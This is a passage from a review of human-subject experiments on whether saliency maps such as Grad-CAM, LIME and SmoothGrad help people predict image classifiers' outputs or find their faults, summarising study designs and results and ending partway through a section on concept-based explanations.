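# Human-subject tests of whether saliency maps help people predict or debug models

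## What a saliency map is and what the tests ask of people

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture that marks how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output, according to some calculation. Most are made for image classifiers, which sort pictures such as photographs or X-rays into categories, but the maps can also mark words in a text. Developers hoped that showing people what a model relied on would help them understand it better, catch its faults and know when to follow it. In human-subject tests of this idea, researchers give people a task, show some of them the maps, and compare how well those with and without the maps do.

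A classifier network computes a score for every category on a fixed list, usually converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the category with the highest one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a photograph for which Google's Inception network ranked "electric guitar" first with a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" second with 0.24 and "Labrador" third with 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, so the top answer was wrong, and the probabilities don't show why. A saliency map adds a location. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Each map is for a single category, so a map for "Labrador" on the same photograph would look different.

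### From class scores to a heatmap

The procedure that computes a saliency map is called an attribution method. The simplest one takes the gradient of the class score, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses the problem that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero because the score has already levelled off. Its method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. The values over all pixels then add up to the difference between the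 model's outputs for the two images.

Grad-CAM, by some distance the method that experimenters use most, works deeper inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, the last stage at which the network still keeps track of where things are in the picture. That layer holds a stack of small grids, known as feature maps or channels, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. In the older networks VGG and AlexNet the grids measure 14 by 14 cells. The first step gives each channel a weight for the class in question:

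$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The formula takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of the channel and averages over the grid. A large positive weight means that more of this pattern would raise the score. The second step adds the channels together, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative total to zero (the operation that engineers call ReLU):

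$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a network has only two channels, one for pointed ears with a weight of 0.8 for "cat" and one for grass with a weight of −0.3. A cell with a value of 5 for ears and 0 for grass gets 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the values are swapped, the cell gets −0.3 × 5 = −1.5, which is replaced with zero. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

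Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values to keep only the regions that support the class. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. But dropping these values means a viewer cannot tell a region that counted against "cat" from one that made no difference, since both stay blank. The grid is also coarse, so the map can show where the cat is but not separate its stripes from its ears.

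LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the network at all. It divides the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels and produces many variants of the picture with a random selection of segments greyed out. The classifier processes each variant, and LIME records the probability it returns for the class of interest. LIME then fits a simple linear model to these records, one that predicts the probability from which segments were visible, and it counts variants close to the original more heavily than those with most of the picture missing. In symbols, the fit keeps the following sum small:

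$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for a variant, $g(z')$ is the linear model's guess from the list of visible segments, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of segments (ten in the guitar example) keeps the result readable. The finished map shows the segments with positive weights and greys out the rest.

The linear model approximates the network, at best, only near the picture it came from, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two cases where it fails. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", LIME can't point to a segment that explains the label, because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the network's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the picture, no linear model will describe it accurately.

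Display choices also affect what participants see. Smilkov and colleagues report that a few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and that the map may look almost black unless one caps those values. A map can show negative values in a separate colour or show only magnitudes, and they found that the better choice varied with the set of images.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

A saliency map can be judged by whether it is faithful, plausible, and useful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. Usefulness is a separate property that depends on the task, such as predicting the model's next answer or making a better diagnosis.

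A map can be plausible without being faithful. An edge detector, a standard filter that traces the outlines in a photograph, produces pictures in which the object stands out without using the classifier at all. Adebayo and colleagues gave this warning and proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning. They reason that a network's parameters contain everything it has learned. If replacing the parameters with random numbers hardly changes the map, then the map cannot depend on what the network learned and is of no use for debugging.

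A saliency map may also look implausible and still be accurate. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the seemingly random pixels in a speckled gradient map may really be central to the network's decision, even though the natural reaction is to call such a map noisy and clean it up. Because they had no ground truth, they judged their own method largely by whether the highlights fell on the object, which is a test of plausibility.

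If people perform better with saliency maps, that does not show that the maps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme, invented example of a heatmap for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though every map is false as an account of what the model did.

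A faithful map may still not be useful. It shows where in the image the relevant information lies, but not what the network does with that information. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, treats this limit as central. The viewer may also have a different question from the one the map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Highlighted fur may help with the second question but be irrelevant to someone who wonders why the model answered "dog" rather than "cat". Most common methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, are built for the first kind of question, but the maps they produce don't indicate this.

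Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A completely faithful explanation would be the whole network, which nobody can read, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a graded standard instead of a yes or no. The degree is hard to measure. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one after another, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with their maps. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method with sharper-looking output. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and an image with a patch covered may be unlike any image in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on such tests for a related reason. They could find no empirical method for telling whether an odd-looking map came from a fault in the model or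 in the attribution method. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found that the three properties did not all favor the same method. The study assigned 166 people to maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM improved people's ability to judge the classifier the most, while Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, which covered faithfulness and several other properties.

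### Why test people at all

If usefulness does not follow from the other two properties, researchers have to measure it. The programme for doing so goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), although the papers that introduced LIME and Grad-CAM had already included experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that the field relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted evaluations into three levels.

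Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels of evaluation. The highest, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part and the experimenter can control more of the conditions. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal score as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or method. They also insisted that real tasks should determine the design of the simplified ones, and that formal scores should track performance in real settings. A good result at a lower level is therefore informative only to the extent that it predicts results at the level above.

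### Predicting, finding faults, relying

Two of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim listed have shaped the experiments most. Both measure simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as first described, the participant also sees the output and works out what change to the input would make the model answer differently. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made this second task easier to score by having the experimenter alter the input and the participant predict the new output. For example, if a classifier answers "dog" and the heatmap highlights a ball in the grass, the participant might have to predict the classifier's answer after the ball is painted out.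 *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same version of the task to explanations of language models.

In forward simulation, a correct prediction doesn't show that someone understands the model if the explanation reveals the output. LIME explanations usually include the predicted probability. A heatmap can reveal the output less directly, since a map that highlights the Labrador and ignores the guitar leaves little doubt about which class it explains. Hase and Bansal, who worked with text and tabular data, therefore showed people explanations for one set of examples and tested them on another. They also balanced the test cases between right and wrong model outputs, so that people couldn't do well just by naming the true answer, and required a prediction for every case.

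The second outcome is fault detection. The faults of most interest are spurious correlations, features that go with the right label in the training data without defining the class. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. This only suggests that the maps help, because there was no comparison with people who looked for the problem without them. Experiments make that comparison, usually with a fault that the researchers plant so that they know what participants should find. The best-known example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the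 snow.

The third outcome is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in a model as a whole. They remark that in their guitar example, the highlighted fretboard increases trust in the classifier even though its answer was wrong, because the error now looks reasonable. That added trust may be justified for someone deciding whether to deploy the network, but it gives someone judging this particular label a reason to accept a mistake.

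The basic measure is the same for all three outcomes:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with maps} - \text{accuracy without maps}$$

The second term needs a proper baseline, a condition in which people see the same image and the same information about the model and lack only the map. Otherwise the difference may come from seeing the model's answer. Even with a proper baseline a single number can mislead. Imagine 200 people who accept or reject the labels of a bird classifier, half of them with heatmaps. The figures, all invented, are these:

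| | Without maps | With maps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels that people accept | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Wrong labels that people reject | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Accuracy if half the labels are right | 65% | 70% | +5 points |
| Accuracy if 80% of the labels are right | 68% | 82% | +14 points |

People behave identically in the last two rows, and the gain nearly triples because the mix of cases changed. In both rows the maps make overreliance worse, with people accepting 50% of the wrong labels instead of 40%. Where 80% of the labels are right, a participant who accepted every label without looking would score 80%.

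### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

Müller sorts experiments by what the participant has to judge. In an AI-focused task, the participant judges what the model will answer, whether it is right, which image regions affect its answer, or whether it depends on an artefact in the data. In an image-focused task, the participant uses the model's help to answer a question about the picture, such as which species of bird it shows or whether there is a tumour in it. A little over half of the studies in the review are AI-focused, about 40% are image-focused, and a few are both. Simulatability and fault detection tasks are AI-focused. Reliance tasks can be either, since some experimenters ask whether people agree with the model and others ask for a diagnosis and check how far it follows the model's.

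The distinction matters because people need different things from a map in each task. Someone predicting a classifier's output has little other information about the classifier, so even a rough indication of which parts of the image affect it could help. Someone identifying a bird can already see the bird and the model's answer, so the map has to add something to those, and it may draw attention to the wrong place. Some researchers have therefore warned against using AI-focused tasks as a substitute for real decisions, since the two can favour different explanations. Müller still considers AI-focused tasks because developers and safety evaluators need to know about the model itself.

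The wording of a task is a poor guide to the ability it tests. To "predict what the model will answer", participants may need to notice a bias in one experiment and understand why the model confuses two similar classes in another.

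## Experiments in which people predict the model's output

Researchers ask people to predict either what the model will answer or only whether its answer will be right. The second question is easier to answer correctly by guessing when the model is usually right.

### Learning from examples with maps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would detect a cat, or a horse, in a photograph. The classifier was a VGG16 network that could assign several of its 20 labels to one picture. The team chose not to maximize the network's accuracy because they wanted to know whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

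Each participant worked through 14 photographs, seven for each animal. Each photograph came with 12 similar pictures from the training set and the classifier's result for each. The classifier had correctly found the animal in six of these pictures, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Participants listed two or three features they thought the classifier was sensitive to and two or three they thought it ignored. Then they predicted its output for the new photograph and rated their confidence. They earned £8, plus 50 pence for every correct prediction.

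The experiment had a 2×2 design. Half of the participants saw a saliency map beside each example, and half did not. Within each group, half saw a bar chart of the classifier's ten highest scores for each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the individual pixels. Participants never saw a map for the new photograph itself, so the maps could help them only if they applied what they had learned from the examples.

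Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, and those without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence for a small gain, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and the study had only 64 participants. Showing the scores had no significant effect (p = 0.169) and did not change how well the maps worked. Confidence was the same in all four groups, at "slightly confident".

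Even the better figure is low, since a participant who predicted "detected" every time would have scored 71%. The classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 test photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly, and in nine of every 12 examples. Participants tended to assume that the classifier would be right. They predicted a correct output in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. Averaged over all groups, their accuracy was 79.4% where the classifier was right, 46.9% where it reported an absent animal and 36.7% where it missed one.

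In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues report higher accuracy on the classifier's errors, at 49.2% when it reported an absent animal and 43.8% when it missed one. Both sets of figures fit the overall averages if the lower set covers all participants and the higher set covers only those who saw maps. If so, the maps raised accuracy from about 30% to 44% on missed animals and from about 45% to 49% on absent ones, and made no difference where the classifier was right. The team did not test this. They also warn that their design can't support conclusions about separate types of outcome, partly because it included no photographs in which the classifier correctly reported no animal.

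The maps had a much larger effect on which features people said the model used. The team sorted participants' answers into features that a map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs, fur, outline or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour, contrast and blur. Features that a map could mark made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who didn't. For horses, people who saw maps named legs, outline, tail and belly much more often, while those who didn't named the background and colours.

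Nobody independently established what the network relied on, so it is unknown whether the people with maps named the right features. If poor contrast made the classifier miss a horse, no map could have shown that, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that the highlights drew attention away from such causes. The maps for missed animals were also nearly blank. If the gain on missed animals is real, it probably came from the maps of successful detections, from which people could infer what a new photograph would have to contain for the classifier to detect the animal.

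### Maps and feedback in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and returns a short answer. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, compared saliency maps with simply telling people how the model had answered earlier questions. They recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others tried to pick its exact answer from the 1,000 it could give.

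Some workers received feedback after each practice prediction. Some saw a Grad-CAM map or the model's own attention map, which shows how heavily the model weighted each part of the picture and each word of the question. Others saw bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, but not the answers.

Feedback improved workers' predictions. Before receiving it, they correctly judged whether the model would be right in 62.66% of cases, slightly above the 58.29% they would have scored by always answering "right". Feedback raised their accuracy by 13.09 percentage points. On the harder task of predicting the model's exact answer, accuracy rose from 21.27% to 51.11% with feedback. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43% on this task, so feedback taught people more than which answer was most common.

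Neither kind of map made a significant difference, nor did the confidence bars. This held when workers saw them with feedback, when they saw them only in the practice phase, and when they had no feedback.

The habits that people learned from feedback help explain the gap. The model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph showed. Asked for the time, it gave answers such as "daytime" rather than a clock time. It counted people badly and relied on the rough layout of the scene. A map of one photograph doesn't reveal these habits, which become visible over many photographs.

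The maps did contain some information about the model's failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether the model would be right. One that used the question and ordinary image features reached 65% accuracy, and one that used the question and the Grad-CAM map reached 73.14%. The researchers give these figures only for perspective and don't conclude whether people or programs are better at the task. Still, the result suggests that the workers didn't benefit from the maps at least partly because they had trouble interpreting them. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they also found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

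Other experiments on visual question answering have had better results, but most tested the map together with other changes. In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), people saw a photograph, a question and the correct answer, and judged whether the model had answered correctly, which it had half the time. With a map and a written justification, people's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70.0%. On a second set of pictures, for which the model named an activity, their accuracy rose from 51.5% to 80.5%.

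No group saw the map alone, and the text could reveal the hidden answer because the system wrote it to justify whatever answer the model had given, right or wrong. If the model mistook another activity for vacuuming, the text would justify "vacuuming", and a reader who knew the correct answer could tell that the model was wrong. A version that produced text without a map reached 61.5% and 76.5%. The further rise with the full system can't be credited to the map, because the researchers found that adding the pointing component also improved the text.

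Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, compared different kinds of explanation by dividing 90 people into six groups of 15. Across more than 10,000 trials, participants predicted whether a model would answer correctly. The control group had no explanations. Of the other five groups, one saw attention maps, one saw maps that picked out whole objects, and one could redraw the attention map and watch how the answer changed. Another saw boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects were related and a written explanation, and the last had every kind of explanation. After each prediction, all participants learned the true answer, the model's top five answers and its confidence.

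Every group with explanations predicted more accurately than the control group. The difference was significant where the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not where it was right (p = 0.061). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the chi-squared test assumes independent observations and each group's trials came from only 15 people. The choice of questions may also have favoured the maps, because a map can help more when the answer depends more on the picture. Alipour and colleagues left out yes-or-no and counting questions, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues' model answered largely by habit.

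In Müller's account, a 2021 study by Ray and colleagues found that maps did not help people judge whether the model would be right. People tended to infer a correct answer when the map highlighted informative areas. This inference can be wrong, because a model can attend to an umbrella and still get its colour wrong. Müller lists their 2019 study both among those in which maps did not help people predict the model's answer and among those whose results varied with factors such as the quality of the maps. She found no image study in her review in which maps consistently helped people predict the model's answer.

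### Naming the object from a heatmap

In a 2026 experiment, participants tried to work out from a heatmap which object a vision-language model was responding to. Such models, which include CLIP, convert both pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and score how well a text fits a picture by how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. A user can therefore request a saliency map for any phrase, including the name of something that isn't in the photograph.

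Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that the maps often go wrong in that case. Someone who requests a map for "cat" on a picture of a dog may get one that highlights the dog. They attribute this to overlap between the embeddings of the two words. If the attribution method is linear in the text embedding, which is exactly true of some methods and roughly true of others, then

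$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos(\theta)\,V_{\text{dog}} + R$$

Here $V_{\text{cat}}$ and $V_{\text{dog}}$ are the maps for the two words, $\theta$ is the angle between their embeddings, and $R$ is the map for the part of "cat" not shared with "dog". The cosine of $\theta$ is rarely small. It averaged 0.59 across all pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and never reached zero. The proposed repair subtracts whatever the "cat" embedding shares with a list of other concepts, then computes the map from the remainder.

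To test whether the repaired maps were easier to interpret, the team recruited 200 people from 21 countries. They chose 50 photographs that each contained at least two kinds of object, and made maps for two objects in the photograph and one that was absent. They used five attribution methods, each with and without the repair, which produced 1,500 heatmaps. Participants saw a heatmap but not the word used to make it, and answered whether the model was focusing on the first object, the second, or neither. They were significantly more accurate with the repaired maps (p < 0.001), and accuracy also varied significantly between attribution methods.

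The task measures how clearly a map points to the phrase it was computed for, but not whether maps help people predict a model's behaviour. The experiment had no group without maps, and such a group could only have guessed, with a one-in-three chance of being right. The model also made no decision for participants to predict, because the experimenters chose the word. A participant who correctly answers "horse" has worked out what the experimenters typed, but hasn't learned whether the model would label the picture "horse" or whether that label would be right.

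The scoring can also penalize faithful maps, because it treats a map for an absent object as good only if it points to nothing in particular. If a model gives "sheep" a fairly high score because of a horse in the picture, a map that highlights the horse is faithful, but a participant who answers "horse" gets no credit. Bilgiç and colleagues partly address this concern with a separate test of faithfulness, in which they blurred or restored the highlighted pixels and recorded the model's score for the original phrase. By that measure, the repaired maps were about as faithful as the originals or slightly more so.

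The experiment also favoured the repair. The list of concepts to subtract contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one, so the repair removed the overlap that would have misled participants. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not know which confusions to expect.

### Which errors maps help people predict

The clearest case of harm comes from an experiment that used only photographs the model had misclassified. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, and told them that an algorithm had misidentified it. The workers had to pick the classifier's label from five options, of which the other four were drawn at random from the remaining ImageNet labels. Workers who were given maps saw five for each photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad,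 and three that blacked out everything except the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture.

In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them, but the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then repeated the comparison with 200 new photographs, using the same ones in both conditions and a separate set of workers for each. Accuracy was again higher without maps, at 73% compared with 63% (p < 0.01).

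They had also sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the error. The results of the second experiment were as follows:

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object looks like something else | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The model chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The whole object looks like another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
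| The model relied on the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The losses for similar appearance and for background were statistically significant in both experiments. The small gains in the first two rows appeared in both experiments but were not significant in either. Because more than half of the photographs involved similar appearance, that row accounts for about ten points of the overall loss, and the other rows roughly cancel out.

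The test's design partly explains the loss. If a picture shows a husky and the options are a malamute, a toaster, a canoe, a lampshade and a bagpipe, anyone can choose the malamute by its looks without knowing anything about the classifier. A map that highlights the dog's head adds nothing, and it can lower accuracy if it makes the worker search for a toaster-like shape in the highlighted patch. If the four wrong options had been similar breeds, the baseline would have been lower and the maps might have done less harm, but they would hardly have shown why the model preferred one breed to another. Müller reports that participants in a study by Colin and colleagues could not learn from maps which of two similar fox species a model would name.

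A map is better suited to the errors in the first two rows of the table, where the question is which part of the image the model used. In one of Shen and Huang's examples, the classifier probably mistook the dome of a restaurant for the canopy of a rickshaw. Highlighting the dome shows the worker which shape to compare with the options. If a photograph contains several objects, a map can show which one the model classified. The data are compatible with a modest benefit for these errors, but 64 photographs were too few to establish one.

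The background errors are harder to explain, because knowing the location should help with them too. For example, the classifier labelled a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain" when it had no curtain. Workers without maps could infer this label from the whole scene. Those with maps saw three versions of the picture with at least half of it blacked out, and may have looked for a curtain in the part that remained. Other possible reasons, according to Shen and Huang, are that the maps were inaccurate, particularly where the classifier failed, and that the five maps on one page interfered with each other. They assigned the causes of the errors by inspecting the photographs, so "background" is their judgement of what went wrong, which they did not test in the network.

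These losses seem to contradict the results of Alipour and colleagues, whose participants gained most where the model was wrong. Müller found the same pattern in several other studies that asked people about the model. She cites Yang and colleagues' suggestion that maps help people separate what is easy for them from what is easy for the model. For example, a person who sees an obvious cat assumes that the classifier will recognize it too, and a map that highlights the carpet corrects that assumption. Shen and Huang's workers already knew that the classifier had failed, so they didn't have that assumption to correct. They needed to know which wrong label it had given, and for most of their photographs the highlighted area wasn't enough to tell them.

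The cause of the error matters in other experiments too. Müller reports that in a study by Folke and colleagues, maps helped people predict wrong answers more when the image had been altered to fool the classifier than when the classifier had made an ordinary mistake. She concludes that maps can help when a model uses parts of the image other than those that should define the class. Shen and Huang's background errors fit that description, but the maps did harm in that study. However, their workers judged each photograph separately and never learned the right answer, so they couldn't find out whether the classifier made the same kind of mistake on other photographs.

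## Experiments in which people learn from maps and are then tested without them

A heatmap that people see while they predict a model's answer can reveal that answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which the maps encode the answer and nothing else. Participants would then predict perfectly but learn nothing about the model. A teach-then-test design avoids this problem by having participants study examples with maps and then predict the model's answers for new pictures without maps. They can do better than people who studied without maps only if the maps helped them work out a rule that also holds for the new pictures.

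Alqaraawi and colleagues, like Hase and Bansal, had already withheld the explanation during the test. Hase and Bansal's participants always went through the examples first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have raised the later scores. Colin and colleagues changed this procedure by putting each participant in a single condition. They also left out the true labels during teaching, because participants had to learn what the model would answer, whether or not it was right.

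### Three sessions of teaching and testing

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Each person worked with one classifier that sorted pictures into two classes. In each of three sessions, the participant studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, for a total of 15 examples and 21 predictions. The five examples remained available during the test so that poor memory would not lower the score.

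The team screened participants with a practice task using pictures of cats, a quiz on the instructions, and, in each test, a repeated example whose answer was still on the screen. It excluded anyone who failed any part, which left 723 people across three experiments. The results therefore describe attentive people who had already shown they could do this kind of task.

Each experiment had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, and occlusion, which slides a blank patch across the picture and records how far the class score falls. A seventh group saw no maps. The eighth saw placebo maps of "bottom-up" saliency, which estimate from the picture alone which parts would catch a viewer's eye. These maps gave participants something to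 look at but contained no information about the classifier.

The outcome measure is a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new picture $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without maps. If people who studied with maps are right 80% of the time and people who studied without them are right 64% of the time, the score is 1.25. The overall utility score combines the three sessions.

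The utility score is a ratio, so its maximum depends on the accuracy of the group without maps. Perfect predictions would score 1.61 if that group averages 62%, but 1.33 if it averages 75%. The same score can therefore mean different things in different experiments.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In the bias experiment, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the pictures shown, so a participant who just named the animal would have scored 50%. In the leaf experiment, the classifier separated two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, that people can't tell apart by the leaf's outline. Participants had to notice finer features such as the veins or the margin. The third experiment used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of its answers were wrong.

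The table gives the average accuracy without maps, followed by the utility scores. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no maps.

| | Huskies and wolves (242 people) | Leaves (240 people) | Foxes (241 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
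| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

People who had studied Grad-CAM maps for the biased classifier predicted 82% of its answers correctly, about 21 percentage points more than people without maps, and the gap was about as wide in the last session as in the first. Fifteen examples without maps were evidently not enough for most people to discover that the background affected its answers.

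With the leaves, the benefit was smaller, and part of it was faster learning. The group with plain gradient maps led the group without maps by 13 points in the first session but only 4 in the third. The SmoothGrad group's lead shrank less, from 13 points to 8.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it was the only one that helped significantly in both experiments, although Grad-CAM has a higher average across the two. Significance also exaggerates the differences between methods in the leaf results, where Integrated Gradients was significant at 1.11 and Grad-CAM was not significant at 1.10.

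The plain gradient was among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the feature explains the difference. A plain gradient map breaks a large area such as snow into scattered specks, and viewers may not realize that the specks belong together. Its fine detail suits the veins of a leaf, while Grad-CAM's grid and the occluding patch are too coarse for them. This explanation fits the scores, but the team did not test it separately.

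No method helped with the foxes. The group without maps didn't improve from the first session to the last either, which suggests that participants found little to learn from these examples. Colin and colleagues found that neither the usual automatic scores for faithfulness nor the visual complexity of the maps explained the failure. They then cut out the patches that the maps marked as most important for each class and calculated how similar the patches would look to a person. The fox patches scored between 0.38 and 0.41, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves. They concluded that a map can direct someone to the ears of both foxes without showing which ear shape indicates which species.

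One of their results doesn't fit this account. For Integrated Gradients on the leaves, the similarity score was 0.411, slightly above every fox score, yet those maps helped significantly. Similar-looking patches may make a map less useful, but they can't be enough on their own to make it fail. The experiments also differ in how simple the rule is. The wolf rule is just "snow means wolf", and nobody has found a rule that simple behind the fox errors.

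### What the placebo shows

Colin and colleagues conclude from the placebo groups that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak. The placebo groups were 3 points less accurate than the groups without maps on huskies and wolves and 4 points less accurate on foxes, but slightly more accurate on leaves. Colin and colleagues don't report whether the losses were statistically significant. With about 30 people per group and 21 predictions each, two equally able groups would differ by 3 points or more by chance about a quarter of the time. Most of the loss on foxes comes from a single session, in which the placebo group scored 48.5%.

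Bottom-up maps could still plausibly mislead participants. They tend to highlight whatever stands out, which in an animal photograph is often the animal. A participant who took the highlighting as a clue would look away from the snow.

The placebo maps give firmer evidence that Grad-CAM helped on huskies and wolves because of what its maps revealed about the classifier. The placebo maps did not raise scores on that task, as they would have if any colourful map helped by making people study the picture more carefully.

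### Adding concepts to the maps

If maps fail because they leave out what the model looks for, then supplying that information should help. *CRAFT* (2022) tested this with the same three tasks and the same sequence of teaching and testing. Its method collects pictures that the classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into crops, and records the network's internal activations for each crop in a table $A$. It then splits the table into two smaller ones:

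$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf{T}}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a "concept", a pattern of activation that recurs across crops, and the matching column of $U$ gives the strength of that concept in each crop. Since no entry is negative, the method describes every crop as a sum of parts. For the dog breed "English springer", the crops with the strongest values showed eyes, noses and fluffy ears.

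The method determines which concepts matter to the classifier by varying their strengths at random and measuring how much of the resulting change in the output is due to each. It then draws a map for each concept, showing where that concept occurs in a particular picture. One group of participants received the concepts and the maps, and another received only the concepts. A third received concepts from ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments.

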